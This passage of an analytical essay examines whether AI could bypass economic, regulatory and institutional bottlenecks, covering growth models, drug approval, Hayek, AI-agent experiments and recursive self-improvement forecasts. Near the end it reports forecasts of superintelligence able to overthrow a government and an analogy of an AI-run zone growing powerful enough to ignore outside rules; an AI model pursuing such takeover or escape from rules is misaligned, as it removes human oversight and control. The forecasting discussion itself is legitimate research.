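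Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an AI that becomes almost infinitely productive at 90% of tasks but remains useless at the other 10%. With *σ* at 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Benjamin Jones uses the same formula, 1/*h*², to argue that bottlenecks are powerful, emphasising how little AI achieves while people still do most of the tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu focus on the large gains once people do only a few.

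Under the formula, growth could also stay ordinary for a long time and then take off. Suppose AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year and is infinitely productive at them. In the first year, *h* falls from 100% to 99% and output grows by 2%. When *h* falls from 10% to 9%, the same amount of automation raises output by 23%, because people can concentrate on the few remaining tasks. So modest growth today is weak evidence against explosive growth later.

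Even with the *σ* of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, automating 90% of tasks would raise output about 27-fold. The bigger uncertainty is how long this would take. Output would grow about 30% a year if the rise took 13 years, but only about 7% a year if it took 50. The calculation depends on workers and other resources being able to move freely to the remaining bottlenecks. If they all stayed where they were, the hundredfold rise in the earlier case would shrink to tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if AI multiplied the work done on each task by only ten, output could rise no more than tenfold, even with full automation.

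They think physical resources leave plenty of room for growth. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and buildings and roads cover only about 1.5% of the habitable land. They take delays in building machines and factories more seriously but consider them unlikely to prevent explosive growth. When Patel suggested that robots could build a new industrial city in the desert, Erdil found that more plausible than an explosion in software alone. He added that making chips depends on materials and suppliers from around the world, so the robots would have to copy much more than one city.

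Most of this growth would come without shortcuts, from far more workers and machines and from the inventions that extra researchers produce in the usual way. It could make people very rich without shortening every process, because nobody can make more time. An economy a hundred times the size of today's might test a hundred times as many drugs at once, if enough patients volunteered, but a five-year safety study would still take five years.

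## Whether people and institutions would allow the shortcut

After a five-year safety study, a regulator must still accept the results, and doctors must be willing to prescribe the drug. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect steps like these to set the pace of change, however capable AI becomes. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as similar to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades.

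### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion, which people often confuse. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products into actual use, including the changes in work and rules that this requires. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* split diffusion in two and list what slows each stage.

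| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Making a capability reliable enough for a product; waiting to learn from users |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning to use the tool; safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

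Most of these limits lie outside the AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that AI could overcome them by improving its own design.

Narayanan's historical example is the electric factory. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors used them to turn the same shaft and gained little. The big gains came decades later, mostly in the 1920s, when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the factory to suit the work. Getting rid of the shaft was a shortcut, and a better motor would not have led to it. A cleverer owner might have thought of the new layout in 1890, but their existing factory would still have worked and been too expensive to abandon.

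Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where a mistake could kill someone. One of their examples is a tool built by Epic, a hospital records software company, to warn doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, 170 hospitals and care providers have adopted the tool since 2017, but a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that it missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its warnings came after the doctor had recognised the infection.

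But the tool reached 170 hospitals and care providers in about four years. It could spread that quickly because it did not need FDA review, and hospitals learned only afterwards how poor it was. Its failure is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that hospitals are cautious.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people 5,000 years ago but far more power, because of better knowledge, tools and institutions. By the same reasoning, a very intelligent AI would have little power unless it had money, machines or authority, and people can decide whether to provide these.

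Patel takes a similar view of individuals in *the mistake of conflating intelligence*, an essay from May 2026. The world's most powerful people are not the best at abstract reasoning. They have power because many others trust them or accept their authority. Richard Trevithick, who pioneered the high-pressure steam engine, died poor. But Patel adds that Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like Trevithick. A million copies of an AI system are more like a country than like one inventor, so the distinction between intelligence and power may be less reassuring for AI than for people.

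*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, objects that a technology can have a gradual impact at first without being normal. Erdil and Besiroglu's growth calculations illustrate how this could happen. In them, output rises slowly until AI has taken over most tasks, then accelerates sharply.

In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find their central claim almost tautological, since hardly anyone denies that AI has to be used before it can change much. The disputable part is their expectation that this will take decades. They also explain that an AI breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore not evidence against their view, but hospitals or ministries reorganising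 themselves within a year or two would be.

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues, together with Rishi Bommasani, restated their position. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will determine the pace. They value institutions as a source of stability but want them seriously reformed. They criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on AI legal advice.

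The 2025 essay already compared AI to electricity, so this is less of a reversal than it might seem. The restatement puts more emphasis on removing bottlenecks, and its three authors are founding a research organisation, STABL, to study them. If people can reform the rules for testing drugs, those rules are a weaker barrier to shortcuts than the biology of a disease that progresses slowly.

### What happened when AI made one step cheap

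Software companies have already had to adapt to AI that does one part of the work very fast. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44. Some of that rise may have had other causes, and the paper's main estimate of the gain from AI is about 46%.

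Reviewing then became the slow step. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped mainly by giving more of the work to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests a month as before, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

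Here the later step depended on human effort that AI could also supply once the company allowed it. About a third of changes now go in without a human reviewer, which is a small shortcut if human review counts as a separate step. It is less certain that the result is the same. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, but that measure would miss unnoticed security holes or code that nobody will understand in three years.

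The gain also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in collections of code started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. The data from He and colleagues can't separate the effect of age from that of newer programming languages, but long-established organisations may also gain less from AI when working on their old systems.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also measured several later steps. Using data on more than 100,000 developers, they compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by 180%. But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can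 install.

The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to steps that people still do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At that value, output in the earlier two-input example could not exceed about 1.26, however much intelligence increased.

Part of the gap may arise because developers who write more code put more into each release instead of releasing more often. Where there is a real bottleneck, much of it is reviewing and testing, which AI could increasingly do. Choosing what to build and deciding whether it is ready are harder to hand over to AI, because someone has to be accountable for the result.

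After release, an app's success depends on users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after launch. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet. AI could help with either problem, but users would still have limited time.

Fixing security flaws requires more people to agree. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found in software. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers, the people who look after the software. That is about 4% fixed, although some maintainers may have had little time to respond.

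AI can both find flaws and write fixes, so a shortage of programmers is only part of the explanation. A maintainer has to decide whether to accept each fix, and has good reason to be wary of strangers. In 2024 a programmer discovered that a contributor to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, had planted a back door after spending about two years winning the maintainer's trust. AI could help check fixes for such tricks, but the maintainer would have to trust that AI too.

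Whoever runs the software must then install the new version. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used. An AI system could install such fixes if hospitals gave it control of their computers. Progress at this step is limited mostly by authority, and more AI effort would not remove that limit.

### How permission is earned

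Drug approval is the clearest case of a rule that limits the whole process. American rules grew out of disasters. In 1937 a company killed more than 100 people by selling an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, which it had not tested for safety. Congress then required companies to show that new drugs were safe. The sedative thalidomide later caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, and in 1962 Congress also required evidence that drugs work.

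Regulators may still be too cautious, because people harmed by a drug they approved are easier to identify than patients who died waiting for a good one. But a regulator who simply trusted a system's prediction couldn't tell whether the system was reliable or only persuasive. The usual way to find out is to ask for a record of its results.

Utah has approved a pilot in which doctors oversee an AI prescriber less closely as it treats more patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the pilot began in October and lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.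 Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

This removes the doctor's visit from the last of the medicine's seven stages. Permission tends to start with low-risk uses because ruling out rare serious mistakes takes many patients. If the system makes no serious mistake with 100 patients, the company can rule out with 95% confidence only error rates above about 3%. With 500 patients, the limit is about 0.6%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 patients without a serious mistake. An AI system can treat many patients at once, so it could collect such a record quickly for a skin cream whose harms would appear within weeks. For a treatment whose harms appear after ten years, collecting the record would still take more than ten years.

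One system's good record can also help later systems. MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) reports that Bayesian Health received the first FDA clearance for an AI system that continuously monitors patients for sepsis. The clearance followed years of studies and use in several health systems, so the next company will at least know what kind of evidence satisfied the regulator.

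AI is harder to test than a drug because it can change during the trial. Stanford Medicine (2025) points out that a company can update a sepsis algorithm every week and a generative model every day, so by the time a trial ends, its results may partly describe a version that nobody uses any more. The FDA now lets makers of AI medical devices seek approval for planned updates in advance, which helps with small changes. A much more intelligent successor would be a large change, and the regulator might reasonably want new evidence.

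Regulators can move quickly in an emergency. Pfizer and BioNTech applied for emergency authorisation of their covid vaccine on 20 November 2020 and received it on 11 December, while an ordinary FDA review takes about ten months. But the FDA still wanted a trial with tens of thousands of people and about two months of safety data. The developers did not take a shortcut, because they went through all seven stages. They saved most of the time by overlapping stages and by preparing factories before they knew whether the vaccine worked.

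Regulators were slower to accept the more radical idea of infecting volunteers with the virus on purpose, which would have saved waiting for vaccinated people to catch it. Tens of thousands of people volunteered, but Britain didn't approve the first study of this kind until February 2021, more than two months after it had started vaccinating the public. Speed also led to mistakes. In March 2020 the FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some covid patients, and in June it withdrew the authorisation because the drug was unlikely to work.

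These cases suggest that a government can shorten a review from months to weeks when delay is visibly killing people. They are weaker evidence that it would drop a trial because an AI system had predicted the result. A pandemic also puts everyone under pressure at once, and a proposal for a better arthritis drug would not.

### Knowledge that nobody has collected

Institutions give permission, but the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that they also make use of knowledge that no single person has. He was writing against central planning. A planner could calculate the best plan if they knew everyone's resources, skills and wishes, but this knowledge is scattered in pieces among millions of people, and much of it concerns a particular time and place. One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who makes a living from knowing which steamers would otherwise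 sail half empty.

Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers use less of it, even if they don't know that a mine has closed. Some of the knowledge is also tacit. An experienced nurse, for example, may notice that a patient is getting worse before she can explain why.

Someone who finds a shortcut by reasoning alone may lack this kind of knowledge. A planner in a distant office might remove a step from a factory's routine without knowing that the night shift uses it to catch a faulty valve.

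AI could gather much more of this knowledge than a planner in 1945 could. Workers already describe their problems to chatbots, and an agent that handles a company's email and orders has access to much of the company's knowledge. With cameras and sensors, AI could also pick up habits that nobody has described, such as how the nurse looks at a patient.

Other pieces of information would be harder to get, for reasons that have little to do with processing power. People hide information when revealing it would hurt them. A seller won't tell the buyer's AI the lowest price he would accept, and a manager may not report that her department could manage with half its staff. Companies and privacy laws also keep data separate, so a developer whose system works in a thousand firms can't simply combine what it learns from them. Some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts, as Reed argues about customers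 and new products.

AI also has to be in use before it can gather local knowledge from that use. Narayanan calls this a feedback loop between adoption and innovation. He thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, and he points out that self-driving cars took decades to develop. If he is right, a shortcut that depends on local knowledge will be available only after AI has spread through the ordinary process of adoption.

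Hayek's argument is weaker against AI that isn't run centrally. He wanted the people on the spot to decide, and a copy of an AI system could work on the spot in every factory and clinic. The copies could use local knowledge and trade with one another at market prices, as people do. That would avoid the planner's problem, but AI would be working through prices, contracts and separate firms instead of replacing them.

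### Rules for groups of AI agents

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) tested when better rules help groups of AI agents more than greater intelligence does. It defines an "institution" as a set of rules for how agents share, check and use information. In one task, the agents had to pick the right answer out of 12 using 16 clue cards, but each agent saw only a few of the cards. Under the institution, each agent copied its clues into a record, a program checked the record against the cards, and a final model answered from a table of all the checked clues.

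A small model with these rules scored 58 percentage points higher than a model nearly nine times its size without them. Most of the difference came from how many of the clues the agents covered. The small model's group was right 26% of the time when three agents received two cards each, and always right when four agents covered all 16 cards between them. In another task, where several reports repeated the same mistake, rules for checking each report against its source gave the small model a 68-point lead.

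Han also simulated agents that could gain by lying. Inspecting 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from about 27% to 54%, a larger gain than came from having better-informed agents. Punishment had no effect when inspectors could not recognise a lie.

The first result was nearly guaranteed by the design, because the rules gave the final model clues that the larger model never saw together. It fits Hayek's point that a reasoner can't use knowledge that stays with other people. In three other tasks, where the information was available but disorganised, the advantage of having rules depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did just as well without them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro partly made up for their absence. A more intelligent model could do without rules that organised information, but not without rules that supplied missing information.

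The tasks were small and artificial, and most of the models were weak by current standards. The results about lying come from simple simulated agents. When Han gave language models the chance to misreport, the models were honest in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment could not show how they respond to inspections. No agent had a job to protect or a law to obey, and these often keep human institutions from changing.

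### Ways around existing institutions

Firms and countries that refuse a shortcut could lose to competitors that take it. Patel expects automated firms to beat other firms through ordinary competition, and a firm that found a much easier process could undercut those that kept the old one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Jeffrey Ding's argument that past technological revolutions shifted power towards the countries that spread a new technology through their economies, not always the ones that pioneered it. A government that accepts this argument has a strong reason to remove obstacles to AI.

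This reply holds only if a faster competitor is allowed to operate and customers can switch to it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century despite the cost. An airline that dislikes the service can't hire a different controller. Drug companies compete, but they all need the same regulator's approval to sell in a given country. If another country approves drugs faster, each importing country still decides whether to accept the evidence from there. In 2022 the FDA turned down the cancer drug sintilimab, which had worked in a trial in China, and asked for a new trial run in several countries.

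Organisations might also need to change less to adopt more capable AI. The forecasting review describes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that advanced systems could adapt to each workplace, learn on the job and solve problems with their own deployment. Companies already know how to take on new colleagues, so if AI could join in the same way, they might not need to reorganise around it as factory owners did around the electric motor.

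That reply depends on AI being able to learn messy jobs, and it supports fast adoption better than it supports shortcuts. A system that fits easily into an unchanged company will follow the company's existing process. If it proposes dropping a step, someone has to agree, and that may be the person whose job is to do that step.

AI might persuade people and institutions to allow the shortcut. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason evolution would have pushed human abilities to the highest possible level. They answered that human ability depends on training and tools, including AI, as well as biology.

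Their prediction would not rule out persuading people to do something that is good for them, which may be all that a useful shortcut requires. Some evidence suggests that AI is good at this. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. But those people had little to lose by changing their minds. A doctors' association that expects to lose income from AI prescribing may understand the argument for it and still oppose it.

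AI could also help redesign the institution so that fewer people lose out. It could draft a rule that compensates the losers, estimate what the rule would cost, or read applications for an overworked regulator. In Utah, someone designed a sequence of checks that let the state try AI prescribing at low risk, and a capable system could propose many such arrangements. This would help if the obstacle is a lack of good designs or staff. If reformers keep losing a vote in parliament, a better draft helps only if it changes some votes.

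The most radical reply is to build somewhere new, as in Patel's idea of an industrial city built by robots in the desert. The builders could design everything around AI from the start, so they would avoid old factories, job descriptions and habits. Shenzhen is a partial precedent. China allowed foreign investment and market prices there in 1980, while most of the country still had central planning, and a collection of small towns and villages grew into a city of more than 10 million people.

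Shenzhen had the national government's permission and relied heavily on money and customers from neighbouring Hong Kong. In the 2025 conversation with Patel, Besiroglu said that AI would do much better to use existing markets and supply chains than to "set up shop on some island somewhere". Erdil added that the smallest set of factories that could sustain its own growth is not the most efficient one. Patel replied that the East India Company also depended on local workers and still took over much of India. A zone that relied on outside suppliers might therefore become powerful enough to ignore outside rules, but only after a long period when those suppliers could cut it off.

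A robot-run zone would depend on robots doing nearly all physical work, a government providing land and suitable rules, and outsiders trading with it. These conditions are more likely to be met for steel or solar panels than for medicines. The zone could make a drug and test it on animals under its own rules, but it would need human volunteers for trials, and other countries would decide whether to let the drug in.

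A small version of this already exists in Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. Próspera wrote its own rules for business and medicine, and a company called Minicircle has offered an experimental gene therapy there that the FDA has not approved. In 2022 the Honduran congress repealed the law that allowed such zones, and in 2024 the country's supreme court declared them unconstitutional. Próspera has kept operating while it pursues a claim of more than $10 billion against the government.

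## Whether a shortcut in AI research would be enough

Próspera needs patients, suppliers and a government that leaves it alone. A company that wants to improve its own AI models needs much less from outsiders. Its researchers can try a new training method on chips the company already has, usually without asking a regulator. Some forecasters therefore defend the narrower version of the shortcut claim, in which only AI research needs a shortcut and the improved systems then find the other shortcuts.

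Speeding up AI research doesn't count as a shortcut if researchers still go through the same steps. But AI companies have made much of their progress by building bigger data centres, which takes years. If better software alone could bring the same gains, it would be a shortcut because it would replace that step.

### Patel's argument

AI recently solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Patel attributes this to AI's persistence and its ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and he thinks AI research rewards the same qualities.

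The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they valued the idea of group theory more than the answer to any single conjecture. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model better, and is willing to use a method that nobody can explain.

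One possible example is the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers already knew that a technique called attention could carry information across long passages and let computers process them in parallel. A system that had read the whole literature might have invented the transformer then.

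That is plausible, but the right combination is easier to see once someone has shown that it works. In 2015 there were many other promising combinations, and finding the best one would have taken computing time. Also, if every discovery came two years earlier, the field would be two years ahead but would not move any faster, and an explosion requires the gaps between discoveries to keep shrinking.

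Patel then argues that gains in AI research spread to other work. Answering objections, he agrees that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can't edit his videos. But GPT-6 does basically everything better than GPT-3 did, because better learning methods help with many tasks at once. Developers first built reasoning models for school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them in many other fields. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as AI made in the about six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

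Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answered, pointed out that someone has to define a measure before researchers can improve a system's score on it. In her view, turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replied that good measures already exist, mainly how well a model predicts text that its developers kept out of its training data. He also suggested measuring how quickly a model trained only on material from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

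The first measure is hard to cheat, but nobody knows how much better a model must get at predicting text before it can run a clinical trial. A model could fail the second measure because it lacks data. In 1700, for example, nobody had noticed the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that Einstein's theory explained.

Wu also doubted that AI could supply the necessary data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, had compared text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that the text collections explained more of the improvement in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Most of the gain came from better ways of filtering text and producing artificial text, and AI researchers can do both without being experts in medicine or law.

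This answers part of Wu's objection, but the comparison covered only pre-training on public collections. For later stages, AI companies have paid outside experts to write practice tasks, which suggests that their own researchers couldn't supply everything.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) accepts much of the evidence but draws a different conclusion. He expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering behind large experiments. This would make it far easier to try ideas, but he doesn't think it would make the models dramatically different in nature. TasteVal gives him some support. The AI models chose experiments efficiently but invented nothing genuinely new, although the human experts didn't either.

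### When the feedback loop accelerates

Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips. They can then improve the software further. But each improvement is usually harder to find than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first. Whether progress speeds up depends on which grows faster, the effort available or the effort required:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × *k*/*m*

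Here a doubling is a doubling of software efficiency, which is how much a company can achieve with the same chips. Each doubling takes *k* times as much research effort as the one before, and *m* times as much effort is available. Progress accelerates only if *k* is smaller than *m*.

Suppose AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the effort available (so *m* is 2), and the first doubling takes 12 months. If *k* is 1.5, the next three doublings take 9, 7 and 5 months. If *k* is 2, every doubling takes 12 months. If *k* is 3, the next three take 18, 27 and 40 months, so progress slows even though research is fully automated.

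*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes full automation from what it calls self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, computing power for training or other outside inputs.

Nobody has measured *k* well. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled the loop for Forethought and estimated how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, *k* is about 1.8, so each doubling of efficiency would take about 11% less time than the last. At 0.4, each would take nearly three times as long as the last, and at 3.6, about 40% less time. The central estimate therefore implies only slight acceleration, and the range includes both a rapid explosion and a loop that quickly dies out.

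Fast progress does not show that the loop is accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that research can become more productive without the feedback becoming any stronger. In the example where *k* is 3, a tool that doubled the speed of all research would cut the next three doublings to 9, 13 and 20 months. Progress would be twice as fast but still slowing down. A loop can also become self-sustaining before anyone notices a change of pace.

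### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public evidence on the pace of AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

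The main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but said a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

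The result depends heavily on how the scores are analysed. Other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Unreleased models also affect the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos.

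METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

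Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is the most direct evidence on whether a feedback loop could continue, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis behind it.

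Patel also cites the companies' own figures. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures show how much the companies rely on AI, which could rise a great deal without research getting much faster.

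If overall progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If the total doubles from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, software must contribute three, triple what it did before.

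Software progress depends on both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that software progress is two to three times faster, which implies four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she guesses that researchers now get about ten times as much done.

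Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which fits, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved enormously since then, so a slowdown is unlikely now, but Anthropic's staff could still think they work 12 times as fast when they work only four times as fast.

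Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In her calculation, researchers who get ten times as much done improve the models only twice as fast, because the other inputs limit progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% that METR credits to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but researchers also need computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to

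(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If labour and computing power grew in proportion, 45% of the gain would come from computing power under the formula. That would reduce AI's share from 80% to about 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

Dividing the credit between AI and the extra chips is partly a matter of definition, since Anthropic may have provided the chips because AI had made its researchers faster. But Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for considering an explosion driven by software alone, because there would be no extra chips.

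### Computing power as the bottleneck

In 2025, Erdil argued against a software-driven explosion. His central argument was that if research effort rose by many orders of magnitude and little else changed, shortages of computing power and data would probably stop the feedback loop. He also thinks most important software improvements work only at large scale. If so, researchers can't avoid the shortage of computing power by running many small experiments.

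Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection using the production function that economists apply to labour and machines. If the number of chips is fixed and the elasticity of substitution between chips and research labour is below 1, software progress has a maximum speed, however many AI researchers a company adds and however clever they are. Published estimates of the elasticity in the wider economy imply a maximum between 2 and 100 times today's speed. An elasticity of 0.7, which Epoch AI cited from a study of American factories, implies a maximum of about 6 times today's speed.

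That would be too slow for Patel's forecast of six years' progress in one year. If chips and software each used to contribute one unit a year, six years of progress is 12 units. Chips would still contribute one, so software would have to contribute 11 times as much as usual. Under the formula, that would require an elasticity above about 0.78. Several published estimates are lower, but they are for other industries.

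Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that those estimates apply to AI research. The estimates come from data in which the ratio of workers to machines changed only about twofold, and they describe the effect of adding workers, not of having cleverer ones. Cleverness seems to matter a great deal in AI research. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one.

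Forethought also argues that researchers need experiments, and chips are only a way to run them. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. Both inputs then grow together, even though the hardware stays fixed.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models are really informative, and that these remain scarce. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress didn't slow. That is a good answer, but the number of AI researchers also grew enormously over those years, which may have hidden the effect of the shortage.

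The same disagreement affects the results of the econometric study of four AI companies. In one estimate, which counted the total computing power available for research, researchers could easily make up for a lack of it. In another, which measured that total against the size of the largest AI models, they could hardly do so at all. The data can't settle the question until someone learns which kind of experiment matters.

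In another informal survey, researchers reportedly expected to keep about a third of their progress with a thirtieth of the computing power. The survey's original source is unclear, so it is weak evidence. If their estimate is right, computing power is less of a bottleneck than the factory estimates imply, since with an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights the researchers would keep only about a tenth of their progress.

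Even a reliable survey of this kind would cover only a thirtyfold imbalance between thinking and chips, but an intelligence explosion could make the imbalance thousands of times larger. AI companies have always added researchers, chips and data together, so nobody has seen how the whole field would progress with such an unbalanced mix.

Forethought expects computing power to be a mild limit at first and possibly a severe one later. In 2025 it gave a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone would have the same effect within a year as training with 100,000 times more computing power.

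### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree

In their November 2026 conversation with Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo gave very different odds of a software-driven explosion, but both think even Erdil's lower figure is high enough that society needs a plan.

A few days earlier, Patel (2026) had interviewed Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development. These forecasts concern different events, so they are less comparable than they look.

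| Forecaster and date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil, April 2025 | Software progress becomes ten times as fast for at least a few months in the next ten years, while the stock of chips no more than doubles | About 10% |
| Forethought, 2025 | Software alone has the effect of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year | 10–40% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | A long-lasting feedback loop with fixed chips, within three years | 10–20% |
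| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | Over 50% |
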